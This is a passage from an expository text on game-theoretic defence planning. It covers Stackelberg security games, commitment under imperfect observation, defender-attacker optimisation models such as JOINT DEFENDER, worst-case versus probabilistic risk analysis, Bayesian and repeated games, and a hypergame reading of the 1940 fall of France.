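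The agreement can fail badly when one patrol has to cover several sites at once. In one of their examples, a patrol guards either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. The defender wants the attacker to choose site 1, which might be a decoy.

| Payoffs with the patrol present / absent | Site 1 | Site 2 | Sites 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

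As leader, the defender guards sites 1 and 2 half the time and sites 3 and 4 the other half. The attacker then averages 3.5 at either site 1 or site 2, and the defender averages 9.5 if the attacker chooses site 1. But an attacker who cannot see the schedule will never go to sites 3 and 4, so the defender has no reason to patrol them. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender always guards sites 1 and 2, the attacker prefers site 2, and the defender gets −2.

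Simultaneous attacks cause a different problem. Suppose the targets are a command post and two depots, and the attacker can hit two of them at once while the defender can cover only one. In an attack on the command post, the defender loses 11 and the attacker gains 3 if the post is uncovered; if it is covered, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. In an attack on a depot, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 if the depot is uncovered; if it is covered, the defender loses nothing and the attacker gains nothing.

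A defender who commits first covers the command post two thirds of the time. This is just enough to divert both attacks to the depots, and the average loss is 5. If the attacker cannot see the schedule, coverage has no deterrent effect. Covering the command post reduces the loss from an attack there by only 1, compared with 3 at a depot, so the defender leaves the post uncovered. The attacker always hits it, and the average loss is 12.5.

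Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the two strategies differ by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and patrols that each covered two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games, and this share rose to 100% as the number of available patrols grew. With two or three attacks, the strategies differed much more often. Random payoffs are a weak guide to any particular defence problem, but a planner who expects several simultaneous strikes should not assume that the Stackelberg schedule is also a Nash strategy.

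### What Red has to see

Blue's schedule works only if Red learns the odds without learning where the battery is tonight. Satellite pictures that arrive a day late would meet this condition.

Errors in observation seem to threaten commitment. Suppose Blue deploys first at the border and Red's scouts identify the deployment correctly 99% of the time. If Red is certain that Blue will deploy for defence, it dismisses any report of an attack deployment as a mistake and stands down. Blue can then get 3 by deploying for attack, so Red's certainty was misplaced. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium gives each side 1. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observation eliminate the first mover's advantage in this way.

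van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. At the border, Blue deploys for defence 99% of the time in that equilibrium. Red always stands down after a report of a defensive deployment, and does so about 49% of the time after a report of an attack deployment. Blue averages 1.99, almost the 2 it would get if Red saw perfectly.

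The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also counts against Bagwell's prediction. It varied the quality of the second player's information across four versions of a similar game and found no support for the prediction among experienced players. Occasional errors by Red's scouts therefore probably do not make commitment worthless.

A short period of observation may do more damage. Suppose Red records the battery's location on 100 nights and treats the share spent at A as the true odds. If Blue covers A 34% of the time, the recorded share falls below one third about 46% of the time, and Red then strikes A. Blue's average loss is about 4.1, worse than in the Nash equilibrium. If Blue covers A 40% of the time, Red makes this mistake only about 9% of the time, and the average loss is about 2.7. Blue therefore needs a larger margin above one third when Red has to estimate the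 odds than when Red knows them exactly.

The attacker may also be unable to see some of Blue's measures. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, points out that a defender cannot build a reputation for how it chooses between options that look identical from outside. It will use whichever is best at the time, and the attacker will expect this. In one of his examples, the leader has four options and gets an average payoff of 6.5 if the follower can learn how often it uses each. The average falls to 3.5 if the follower can tell only which of two pairs the leader's choice came from, and to 2 if the follower sees nothing.

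Camouflage can therefore undermine commitment. If Blue puts convincing dummy batteries at both bases, Red cannot learn the odds, and Blue's expected loss rises from about 2 to 3.75. Blue would do better to hide the battery at night and let Red photograph the site the next morning.

Whether attackers study defences closely enough is an empirical question. Korzhyk and colleagues accept that some may act without surveillance, particularly when security measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. They also cite a terrorist manual as evidence that attackers gather much of their planning information from public sources. A state with satellites and signals intelligence can presumably learn more, including some things Blue would rather hide.

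Red does need to know less in another respect when Blue commits first. Red needs only Blue's schedule and its own values to find its best response. In a Nash equilibrium, it would also have to work out what Blue values, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

### Whether Blue can keep to the schedule

Under Blue's best schedule, Red strikes B every time. A commander who knows this will want to put the battery at B every night and lose nothing. If Red notices and stops trusting the schedule, the two sides return to the Nash equilibrium, and Blue loses 3.75 per raid instead of about 2.

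If Red notices after one raid that Blue has broken its commitment, Blue saves 2 once but loses 1.75 in every later raid, so it should keep to the schedule if it values each raid at more than about 53% of the one before. But the randomising that makes the schedule effective also makes cheating harder to detect. The battery should be at B two nights in three, so one night there proves nothing. If Red becomes suspicious only after ten failed raids in a row, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time, Blue has to value each raid at more than about 94% of the one before for the schedule to be worth keeping.

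Reputation is therefore most convincing as a source of commitment when Blue acts often and expects the contest to last. Conitzer gives this as the standard justification for security games, in which the defender has to act every day while the attacker can watch for a long time before acting once. Some airports and ports have used patrol schedules based on the same reasoning. This reasoning does not apply to a single raid with no history, where only physical constraints or orders that the commander cannot change would hold Blue to its odds.

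Red can check only how often the battery was at each base, not how Blue chose the nights. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study a long-term player who receives private information before each action and faces opponents who see only its past actions. Such a player can build a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for how it uses its information. They prove that it can still secure its Stackelberg payoff under certain conditions, including that opponents can statistically distinguish the kinds of committed player they might face. Red's records might therefore support the right reputation for Blue, even though Red never sees the intelligence reports behind each night's decision.

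### Who leads

Blue has led so far, but Red would also like to lead. Suppose Red commits to striking A slightly more than 37.5% of the time, and Blue knows this. Blue's best response is to keep the battery at A, because leaving A undefended would mean a greater expected loss than leaving B undefended. Red then hits an undefended B on about 62.5% of its raids.

| | Blue's average loss | Red's average gain |
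|---|---|---|
| Blue leads | About 2 | About 2.67 |
| Neither leads | 3.75 | 2.67 |
| Red leads | About 3.75 | About 5 |

Red gains nothing when Blue leads, but almost doubles its average when Red leads. An analyst who makes Blue the leader only because Blue is the client may therefore tell Blue to expect a loss of 2 when Red can impose a loss of 3.75.

Placing the battery first does not make Blue the leader if Blue can still move it after seeing Red commit to a target. For example, Blue might be able to move the battery within an hour, while Red's aircraft need three hours to reach either base along routes that reveal their target. Red is then the leader, because its choice is fixed and visible, and its raids always meet the battery. Fixed defences that take years to build are a clearer case of Blue moving first, because Red can study them and Blue cannot rebuild them before the attack.

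Both sides can also try to lead at once. At the disputed reef, Blue gets 10 if it irrevocably orders its ships to press on and Red learns of the order in time to hold back. But Red can issue the same order. If each side learns of the other's order only after issuing its own, the ships clash and each side loses 50.

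## Buying and placing defences against an attacker who can see them

Blue has to be the leader when it builds fixed defences, such as a hardened fuel depot or a missile-defence site. It needs an investment that still works after Red has studied it, because it can't rely on a random draw, as it could with its mobile battery, or on the secrecy assumed in the Colonel Blotto game.

### Three nested models

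Analysts write this problem as nested optimisation problems. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes three families of model. In the formulas below, w is Blue's investment, x is Red's attack, y is how Blue runs what survives, and C is the cost to Blue.

- An attacker-defender model finds the most damaging attack on an existing system: max over x of min over y of C(x, y).
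- A defender-attacker model finds the best placement of defences when the analyst can value each target separately: min over w of max over x of C(w, x).
- A defender-attacker-defender model finds the best investment in a system whose parts depend on one another: min over w of max over x of min over y of C(w, x, y).

All three are Stackelberg games, usually with exactly opposed payoffs. Red leads in the attacker-defender model and Blue leads in the other two.

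These models assume that Red understands Blue's system perfectly and picks the attack that harms Blue most. *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) calls this assumption strong but prudent, because Blue will fare no worse if Red's model is less accurate. That guarantee fails if Red can strike more targets than Blue planned for.

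### Three depots and two strikes

Suppose three depots can supply 50, 30 and 20 units of fuel, Blue needs 60, and Red can destroy two depots. Blue can afford either to harden one depot, so that strikes on it achieve nothing, or to build a fourth that supplies 15. The table shows Blue's shortfall. It omits attacks on the new depot and one of the others, which never do more damage than the attacks listed.

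| Blue's investment | Red strikes 50 and 30 | Red strikes 50 and 20 | Red strikes 30 and 20 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harden the 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harden the 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Harden the 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Add a depot of 15 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 25 |

Blue should harden the largest depot, which cuts the worst shortfall from 40 to 10. This choice also protects Blue if it has underestimated Red. If Red can destroy three depots, the worst shortfall stays at 10 with hardening but rises from 25 to 45 with the new depot.

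Suppose the largest depot is in a port where Blue cannot harden it. The best single investment is then the new depot. But if Blue can afford two investments, it should harden the depots of 30 and 20, which leaves a shortfall of 10. Building the new depot and making the best second investment alongside it would leave a shortfall of 15.

Blue therefore cannot rank its options once and work down the list as money arrives. U.S. Army doctrine produces such a list by scoring each asset on how essential, exposed and hard to repair it is, and on how likely the enemy is to attack it. Brown and colleagues object to this method with the example of a town that can afford only one bomb-disposal truck and stations it in the centre. If the town had two trucks, it would station them at two other sites instead.

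### Adding attack plans one at a time

A full table of every defence against every attack is practical only for small problems. In *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) imagine protecting three of the seven bridges around San Francisco Bay against an attack on two. That takes 35 × 21 = 735 traffic calculations. But in a modest power grid with 69 lines, there are about 8.4 billion ways to protect eight lines and more than 860,000 ways to attack four.

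If Blue's operating problem is a linear program, the analyst can replace it with its dual. This turns Blue's minimisation into a maximisation, so Red's attack and Blue's response become a single problem that standard software can solve. It helps to penalise the use of a damaged part instead of removing the part from the model. In a model of the Soviet railways of about 1955, Alderson and colleagues subtract two tons from the total for every ton that crosses damaged track, so the operator never gains by using it.

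The three-level model needs a further method, called decomposition:

1. Start a list with any one attack plan.
2. Find the investment that does best against the plans on the list. Red may have better attacks that are not yet listed, so the resulting loss is a lower bound on what Blue can achieve.
3. Find Red's best attack against that investment. Blue can hold its loss to this amount, so it is an upper bound.
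4. Stop if the lowest upper bound found so far equals the lower bound. Otherwise add the new attack to the list and return to step 2.

In the depot example, now with the largest depot impossible to harden, the list of attacks starts with the strike on the depots of 50 and 30. Blue's best defence against that attack alone is to harden the 30, which leaves a shortfall of 10. Red replies by striking the 50 and the 20, which raises the shortfall to 30. With both attacks on the list, the worst shortfall is 30 if Blue hardens the 30, 40 if it hardens the 20, and 25 if it chooses the new depot, so Blue switches to the new depot. Red's best reply to that also causes a shortfall of 25, so the bounds meet and Blue has its answer after listing two attacks.

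In a large model the bounds may take a long time to meet, but the analyst can stop early and report the gap between them. Trying attacks at random doesn't show how close the result is to the worst case. Alderson and colleagues drew 10,000 random attacks of each size on the Soviet railway, and the worst they found was far less damaging than the worst possible.

The undamaged railway could carry 163,000 tons. Four well-chosen cuts reduce this to about 50,000, and seven stop traffic. If the owner first hardens the best six sections, four cuts leave just over 80,000 tons, and ten leave about a fifth of the capacity. A commander can read such figures without following the mathematics, and they don't require an estimate of how likely each attack is.

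### JOINT DEFENDER

*A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) presents JOINT DEFENDER, a defender-attacker model for placing ships and batteries that shoot down ballistic missiles. U.S. planners already had three computer tools for this, but none allowed for an enemy who changes its attack after seeing the defence. One ran on a 32-processor supercomputer and worked down a priority list, placing defences for the most important target first, then the next.

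Planners give JOINT DEFENDER four kinds of information:

- Red's launch sites and missiles, with each missile's range and chance of hitting
- the targets and their values
- Blue's ships and batteries, the interceptors they carry and the positions they could occupy
- the chance that a given salvo, fired from a given position, stops a missile on a given path.

The expected damage from one missile is

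target value × chance of a hit × (1 − chance of interception).

Red chooses launches to maximise the total, within its stocks and a limit on missiles per target. Blue chooses positions and assigns interceptors to possible launches to minimise that maximum. Red's problem gives whole-number answers even when solved as an ordinary linear program, so the analyst can use its dual to combine both sides' choices into one minimisation, without decomposition. A laptop of the time usually found a good plan within two minutes, but proving that the plan was within 1% of the best could take half an hour or more.

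The demonstration used a hypothetical North Korean attack in 2010 on 12 targets in South Korea and Japan. Blue had 146 interceptors across two cruisers, a destroyer, a Patriot battery and a battery of THAAD, a longer-range Army system. The demonstration assumed that every missile that got through would hit. In the lighter attack, Red could fire one missile at each target. In the heavier one, it could fire up to three missiles of any type from each launch site and up to ten at each target.

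| What Red knows about the defence | Damage, lighter attack | Damage, heavier attack |
|---|---|---|
| There is no defence | 103.0 | 829.9 |
| Positions and interceptor assignments | 22.7 | 456.1 |
| Positions only | 1.0 | 394.4 |
| Positions of the land batteries only | Not reported | 355.5 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 152.2 |

The model adds up the damage from every hit, so total damage can exceed the value of the targets. The 12 targets are worth 103.0 in total, but without defences the heavier attack does about eight times that much damage. Brown and colleagues justify this approach for weapons of mass destruction aimed at cities, where later hits continue to do harm, and they offer a version with diminishing damage. For a single radar or command post, the basic version overstates the benefit to Blue of stopping a fifth missile after four have hit.

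The target values are also less well founded than the optimisation that uses them. An analyst scores each target from about 1 to 10 on the four Army criteria, multiplies the scores, takes the natural logarithm and adds 1. The product of the scores for Osan air base is five times that for Seoul, but after the logarithm Osan's value is only 9.9 and Seoul's is 8.3. A different formula could change where the model places the batteries. Brown and colleagues call the example scores completely arbitrary and the logarithm somewhat arbitrary, so their results demonstrate the method but do not support any particular deployment.

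### What secrecy is worth

In the lighter attack, damage falls from 22.7 to 1.0 if Red sees Blue's positions but not its interceptor assignments. To see why, suppose Blue has two perfect interceptors and Red has two missiles, each able to reach either of two targets. Blue can reserve its interceptors in advance for only two of the four possible shots, so if Red knows the assignments, it takes another shot and destroys a target. If Blue can assign its interceptors after the launch, it stops both missiles.

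The true figure should lie between 1.0 and 22.7. Real commanders wait for the launch before assigning interceptors, so 22.7 is too pessimistic. Brown and colleagues got 1.0 by working out Red's attack as if Red knew the assignments, then letting Blue reassign its interceptors against that fixed attack, because solving the realistic sequence exactly would have been much harder. That result is probably too optimistic, since Red might have found a better attack if it had expected the reassignment.

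They use a similar method to value hidden ships or batteries. They remove the hidden units, find Blue's best visible defence and Red's best attack on it, then put the units back where they most reduce the damage from that attack. This reduction is the value of secrecy. In the heavier attack, hiding everything reduces damage by 303.9 compared with full disclosure, but by 242.2 compared with revealing only the defence's positions. A planner should use the smaller figure when deciding whether to pay for concealment, since interceptor assignments are already secret in practice.

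If Red secretly moves its mobile missiles to new launch sites, hiding Blue's ships no longer helps, and damage stays at about 394. The table shows how much damage rises in the heavier attack when Blue loses one unit and Red can see where the rest are.

| Unit removed | Extra damage, known launch sites | Extra damage, secretly moved missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One cruiser | 4.1 | 109.9 |
| Destroyer | 38.2 | 38.2 |
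| Patriot battery | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| THAAD battery | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A buyer would give up the cruiser first if they assume the launch sites are known, but last if they expect Red to move its missiles. A 1% error in the solution is about 4 units of damage, so with known sites the cruiser may be worth nothing. The Patriot's value stays the same because it defends the area around a target, and the direction of the incoming missile hardly matters.

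According to the Naval Postgraduate School, where JOINT DEFENDER originated, the Navy Warfare Development Command funded further work on the model, and the Office of Naval Research made it a long-term programme in 2007. Staff at U.S. European Command used it to study where to place defences for Europe, and the results strengthened the case for putting the ships' Aegis system and its interceptors on land. In war games where one side planned by hand and the other used JOINT DEFENDER, many of the manual planners soon switched to the software. Their preference is a good sign that the software is usable, but it does not show that the software's plans would stop more missiles. By 2017 a Navy programme office was building the model into a command system intended for use by 2025.

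### An oil reserve, a border and a power grid

Brown and colleagues tested the three families on civilian systems, using teams of military officers who gathered data only from public sources.

One attacker-defender model covers the Louisiana section of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where two storage sites feed refineries, ports and pipelines. With no defence, destroying both storage sites cuts output to zero. If the government protects a backbone of critical components that connects the storage sites to the rest of the network, an attacker has to destroy at least seven other components to cut output below half. If it instead protects everything within ten miles of each storage site, three quarters of the capacity survives any number of attacks. Protecting these zones gives the better guarantee, but a planner would need to know the cost of each option to tell which is the better purchase.

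The border study used a defender-attacker model of routes from Mexico into the United States near Yuma, Arizona. An infiltrator picks the route with the best chance of avoiding detection, and the Border Patrol places its sensors and patrols to make that chance as small as possible. The model multiplies the chances of avoiding detection on each stretch to get the chance for the whole route. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the infiltrator's problem becomes finding the shortest path through a network.

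| Border Patrol measures | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Existing security | 4% |
| One checkpoint, one observation post, two road patrols, sensors on up to 15 road segments and one helicopter, all visible | 7% |
| The same with a second checkpoint | 11% |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the existing best route | 60% |

The 60% figure assumes that infiltrators don't know about the ambush, but Brown and colleagues expect them to find out. If those who know take another route and face only the original 4% chance of being caught, the ambush still catches more people than the visible measures as long as more than one infiltrator in eight is unaware of it. Below that share, the Border Patrol would have to vary its roadblocks at random. The percentages are rough, and Brown and colleagues trust the comparison between plans more than any single figure.

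The power grid example used the full defender-attacker-defender model on a standard test network with 48 junctions and 69 lines. Red could cut four lines and Blue could protect eight. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand added $1,000 to the cost.

| Blue's plan | Cost per hour after Red's best attack |
|---|---|
| Protect nothing | $915,023 |
| Protect the four lines Red would cut first, then choose the best four others | $538,192 |
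| Protect the best eight lines | $421,028 |

The middle plan follows a natural rule of thumb but costs 28% more than the best plan. The best plan protects only two of the four lines that Red would have cut in the undefended grid. Red does not attack the other two, because they are less useful targets once Blue has protected lines elsewhere. Hardening the depot of 30 in the depot example is the same mistake, because it blocks the attack Red would have made before the investment and leaves a better one open.

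### The worst attack or the likely attack

Critics of worst-case planning argue that a government cannot prepare for every terrible event and should spend more on the likely ones. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security took this approach in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. Brown and Cox warn that attackers may exploit the defender's own estimates. They also criticise the formula behind much of this work, which multiplies together the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage if it does. In their example, a defender has good records of two methods of attack.

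| Attacks that succeeded | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens its defences against method A. The attackers know their own skill, so they switch to method B, and both groups' success rates almost double. Method A looked more dangerous only because elite attackers had nearly always chosen it.

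Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell had also pointed to a crisis-warning programme with an accuracy standard of 80%. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that simple models could nearly meet that standard by assuming existing conflicts would continue. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a planner most needs to foresee.

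Both sides are partly right. The counterexample shows that the formula is not always a sound guide. But a defender whose records separated elite from ordinary attackers would have avoided the error, so the example also supports collecting better data. Ezell's doubt about scale was fair for the three-level model in 2006, when Brown and colleagues could not yet solve it for a full-sized grid. By 2014, Alderson and colleagues could cite applications in transport, fuel and undersea cables.

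A National Research Council committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment sided with the critics of estimated probabilities. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) report in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the committee faulted the department for failing to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries and for needless complexity. Alderson and colleagues add that analysts cannot validate a probability model of deliberate attacks as they can check one of storms against long records.

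Worst-case planners still judge how likely attacks are. Brown and colleagues suggest that a limit of ten simultaneous attacks on power substations in one region might be suitably conservative, because a larger attack is hard to believe. One of JOINT DEFENDER's four target scores is an estimate of how likely the enemy is to attack that target. Cutting Seoul's likelihood score from 9 to 1 would lower the city's overall value from 8.3 to 6.1 and could draw defences away from it. The model therefore identifies Red's worst attack using values that include Blue's guess about where Red will attack.

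Planning for the worst can also cost more on average. Return to the depots with the largest one impossible to harden. Intelligence officers believe that Red has settled on striking the depots of 50 and 30. Hardening the 30 leaves a shortfall of 10 if Red keeps to that plan and 30 if it adapts. The new depot leaves a shortfall of 25 in either case. If s is the chance that Red keeps to its plan, hardening is better on average when

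10s + 30(1 − s) < 25, which means s is above 25%.

The worst-case rule selects the new depot even if Red is 90% likely to keep to its plan. That makes it a poor rule if Red cannot change its orders, but a better one for an investment that Red will have ten years to study.

Brown and Cox recommend a compromise called robust optimisation, in which the planner considers a range of probabilities and minimises the highest average loss within it. If Blue knows only that s is at least 40%, hardening the 30 has an average shortfall of at most 22, so Blue should harden it. If s could be as low as 10%, the average could reach 28, and Blue should build the new depot instead. Blue still has to justify the range, but that is easier than justifying a single number.

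### Buying interceptors when Red can buy missiles

JOINT DEFENDER takes both arsenals as fixed, so a commander can use it to place interceptors but not to decide how many to buy. A purchase takes years, and Red can use that time to build missiles, decoys or mobile launchers. In a three-level procurement model, Blue would buy first, Red would buy in response, and the model would then work out the attack and the interception.

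How many missiles get through depends on how Red responds to Blue's defences. Suppose Blue has 100 interceptors, each of which stops a missile with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If Red fires 50 missiles, Blue can use two interceptors on each, and on average 0.5 missiles get through. If Red fires 100, Blue has one interceptor for each, and on average ten get through. Any missiles beyond 100 arrive unopposed. If Red instead fires 50 missiles and 50 decoys that Blue cannot tell apart from them, on average five missiles get through, ten times as many as without the decoys.

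To keep stopping 99% of Red's missiles, Blue needs two more interceptors for every missile Red adds. If an interceptor costs twice as much as a missile, Blue has to spend four times as much as Red. At that ratio, Blue will probably lose an arms race against an opponent with a similar budget and a reason to race. An interceptor can still be a good purchase, because the thing it protects may be worth far more than either weapon.

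Interceptor stocks also matter during the fighting. Suppose Red fires 50 missiles and may fire another 50 before Blue can resupply. If Blue uses two interceptors per missile in the first wave, an average of 0.5 missiles get through, but Blue has no interceptors left for a second wave. If Blue uses one per missile, an average of five get through in each wave. Saving interceptors lets fewer missiles through on average when the chance of a second wave is above 10%. An attacker who wants to exhaust Blue's stock therefore gains from making a second wave look unlikely.

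Blue may also be unable to use all the interceptors it has. In JOINT DEFENDER's heavier attack, with Blue's positions visible, Red launched 96 missiles and Blue engaged 53 with 90 interceptors. Blue did not engage the other 43 although it had 56 interceptors left, presumably because most of those were in the wrong place or could not reach that type of missile. Adding interceptors to the same batteries might therefore have made little difference.

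A new shield may also be a worse purchase than a less visible measure after Red responds. Suppose Blue has 50 interceptors and can either buy 50 more or, for the same money, build shelters that halve the damage from every missile that gets through. The table gives damage as the equivalent number of hits on unsheltered targets.

| Red's missiles | Damage with 50 more interceptors | Damage with shelters |
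|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 135 | 45 | 45 |
| 150 | 60 | 52.5 |

Against Red's present force of 50 missiles, the interceptors look five times as good as the shelters. They remain better until Red has 135 missiles. Beyond that the shelters are better, because they reduce the damage from every extra missile, while the interceptors run out. An analyst who tests the options only against Red's current arsenal will recommend the interceptors without asking whether Red could afford another 85 missiles.

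## When the sides do not know each other's aims or capabilities

Blue can count Red's missiles from satellite pictures, but it has to infer what Red wants to hit. In the two-base problem, Blue believed that Red valued A at 4 and B at 8, so it committed to covering A one third of the time, expecting Red to strike B and Blue to lose 2 on average. If Red actually values A at 5, it averages 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 by striking A and only 8 × 1/3 = 2.67 by striking B. Red therefore strikes A, and Blue loses 6.67 on average.

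An error of one point does this much damage because Blue's best schedule is at the point where Red switches targets. If Blue covers A with probability 5/13, or about 38.5%, Red is indifferent between the bases if it values A at 5 and prefers B if it values A at 4. If Red attacks B when indifferent, Blue loses 6 × 5/13 = 2.31 in either case. The extra coverage of A raises Blue's loss by 0.31 if the true value is 4 and lowers it by 4.36 if the true value is 5, so it reduces Blue's average loss when the chance of the higher value is above about 7%. If Blue knows nothing about Red's aims, it can still use the zero-sum mixture, which covers A with probability 62.5% and caps Blue's average loss at 3.75 whatever Red values.

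Mistakes about capabilities can be less dangerous than mistakes about values. Suppose Blue is right about Red's values but assumes its battery stops every strike it meets, when it stops only 80% and Red knows this. With A covered one third of the time, Red averages 2.93 at A and 3.73 at B, so it still strikes B, as Blue expected. Blue loses 2.8 instead of the 2 it expected. It could have cut the loss to 2.4 by covering A only a quarter of the time.

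### Bayesian games

Li and colleagues distinguish imperfect from incomplete information. A player with imperfect information cannot see some of the moves, such as where the battery is tonight. Incomplete information means that a player does not know what game it is in, including the options and payoffs. In 1967 John Harsanyi proposed a way to turn incomplete information into imperfect information, and he later shared a Nobel prize with Nash and Selten for this work.

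Harsanyi replaced the single unknown opponent with a set of possible opponents, which he called types. Types can differ in their aims, weapons or beliefs. Chance draws Red's type at the start. Red learns its type, but Blue knows only the probability of each type, called the prior. A strategy for Red gives a choice for every type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type makes a best response to Blue, and Blue makes a best response to the mixture of types it might be facing.

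Suppose there is a 20% chance that Red values A at 5 and an 80% chance that it values A at 4, and that both sides choose at the same time. In equilibrium:

- Blue covers A one third of the time.
- A Red that values A at 5 always strikes A.
- A Red that values A at 4 strikes A about 22% of the time.

Overall, Red strikes A with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.219) = 0.375, at which Blue has no reason to move its battery. Blue loses 3.75 on average, the same as if it knew Red's type. The Red that values A at 5 gains from Blue's ignorance, averaging 3.33 instead of the 3.08 it would get if Blue knew its type. If the probability of this type were above 37.5%, Blue would cover A with probability 5/13, and the other type would gain instead.

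How Blue should respond to the same doubt depends on the order of moves. With 20% doubt, Blue stays at one third in the simultaneous game but should choose 5/13 if it commits first, because 20% is well above the 7% threshold. A leader loses heavily if it misjudges the point at which Red switches, whereas in the simultaneous equilibrium Red already divides its strikes between the bases.

The simultaneous solution makes the strong assumption that both sides know the 20% and know that the other knows it. Otherwise, Red cannot work out its 22%. Suppose Blue's analysts secretly raise their estimate to 50%, while Red still plans as if Blue believed 20%. Blue now expects a strike on A about 61% of the time, so it should keep the battery at A every night, for an average loss of 2.34. Harsanyi replaced the assumption that the sides know each other's payoffs with the assumption that the prior is common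 knowledge. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calls the new assumption unrealistic and adds that methods without a common prior exist but are not widely used.

### When using a secret gives it away

In a single raid, a side that knows something its opponent does not should use it, but over many raids the opponent can learn from what it sees. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem between 1966 and 1968 for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency was negotiating repeatedly with the Soviet Union and risked revealing what it knew through the positions it took. MIT Press published their reports in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

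A standard game of incomplete information translates easily into a military case. Blue drops supplies at night to agents who can reach only one of two valleys. Blue knows which valley, and Red thinks the two equally likely. Each night Blue flies to one valley and Red patrols one. A drop succeeds only if Blue flies to the right valley and Red is patrolling the other. Red's radar shows where the aircraft went, but Red never finds out whether the agents received anything.

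If there is only one night, Blue should fly to the right valley, and it succeeds half the time. If it does the same every night, Red knows the valley after the first flight and patrols it from then on, so Blue can expect only 0.5 successful drops over 100 nights. If Blue instead ignores what it knows and tosses a coin every night, its flights don't reveal the right valley to Red. A drop then succeeds when Blue flies to the right valley, which happens half the time, and Red is elsewhere, which also happens half the time. About 25 of the 100 drops succeed.

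Blue does not benefit for long from using its knowledge only a little. If it flies to the right valley 60% of the time, it succeeds on 30% of nights at first. But after 100 flights, there is about a 97% chance that the valley Blue has visited more often is the right one, and if Red has kept count, it will be patrolling that valley. Blue does better to save its knowledge for the end. With two nights, its best plan is to choose a valley by coin toss on the first and fly to the right one on the second. This averages 0.75 successful drops, compared with 0.5 if Blue uses its knowledge at once.

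A side can safely act on other secrets, even when doing so reveals them. Suppose Blue has hidden all its valuable equipment at one of two bases, and a strike on the other does no harm. Blue can put its battery at the right base every night. Red will work out where the equipment is but cannot get past the battery. If Blue instead chose the battery's base by coin toss to keep the secret, it would lose the equipment's value on a quarter of nights on average, assuming each successful strike causes the same loss.

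Aumann and Maschler found a rule that covers both cases. In it, p is Red's belief that the first possibility is true, and u(p) is the average payoff Blue can get if it ignores what it knows. In a long contest, Blue's average payoff approaches the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upwards. For the supply drops, u(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that already has this shape, so Blue gains nothing in the long run by using what it knows. For the hidden equipment, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and dips below zero between them. The lowest suitable curve is the straight line at zero, which Blue reaches by revealing everything. In games where u has both arches and dips, the best plan may be to reveal part of the secret early and nothing afterwards.

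The rule assumes that Red sees every move and forgets nothing. If Blue has decoded enemy messages, it may be able to hide the connection between those messages and its actions, for example by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it. The long gap between Haywood's paper and the disclosures that led Ravid to re-examine it shows how well such sources can be kept secret.

### Hypergames and the fall of France

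In a Bayesian game, both sides share a list of possibilities but are uncertain which is true, whereas in a hypergame each side has its own list. The operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977, and in 1979 he and Malcolm Dando applied them to the German defeat of France in 1940. Brumley (2003) notes in *HYPANT* that a player in a hypergame may be wrong about the other side's preferences, its options, or even who is taking part.

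French planners expected Germany to attack either through Belgium in the north or against the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. The hilly Ardennes forest lay between the two. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, the French considered it impenetrable and gave its approaches the lowest priority for defence. The Allies had more divisions on the Western Front than Germany, 151 to 135.

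*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs Bennett and Dando's tables. The numbers below rank the outcomes for Germany from 5 (best) to 1 (worst), and France's ranking is the reverse.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France moves north | France prepares to counter-attack in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4 | 3 | 3 |
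| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3 | 5 | 2 |

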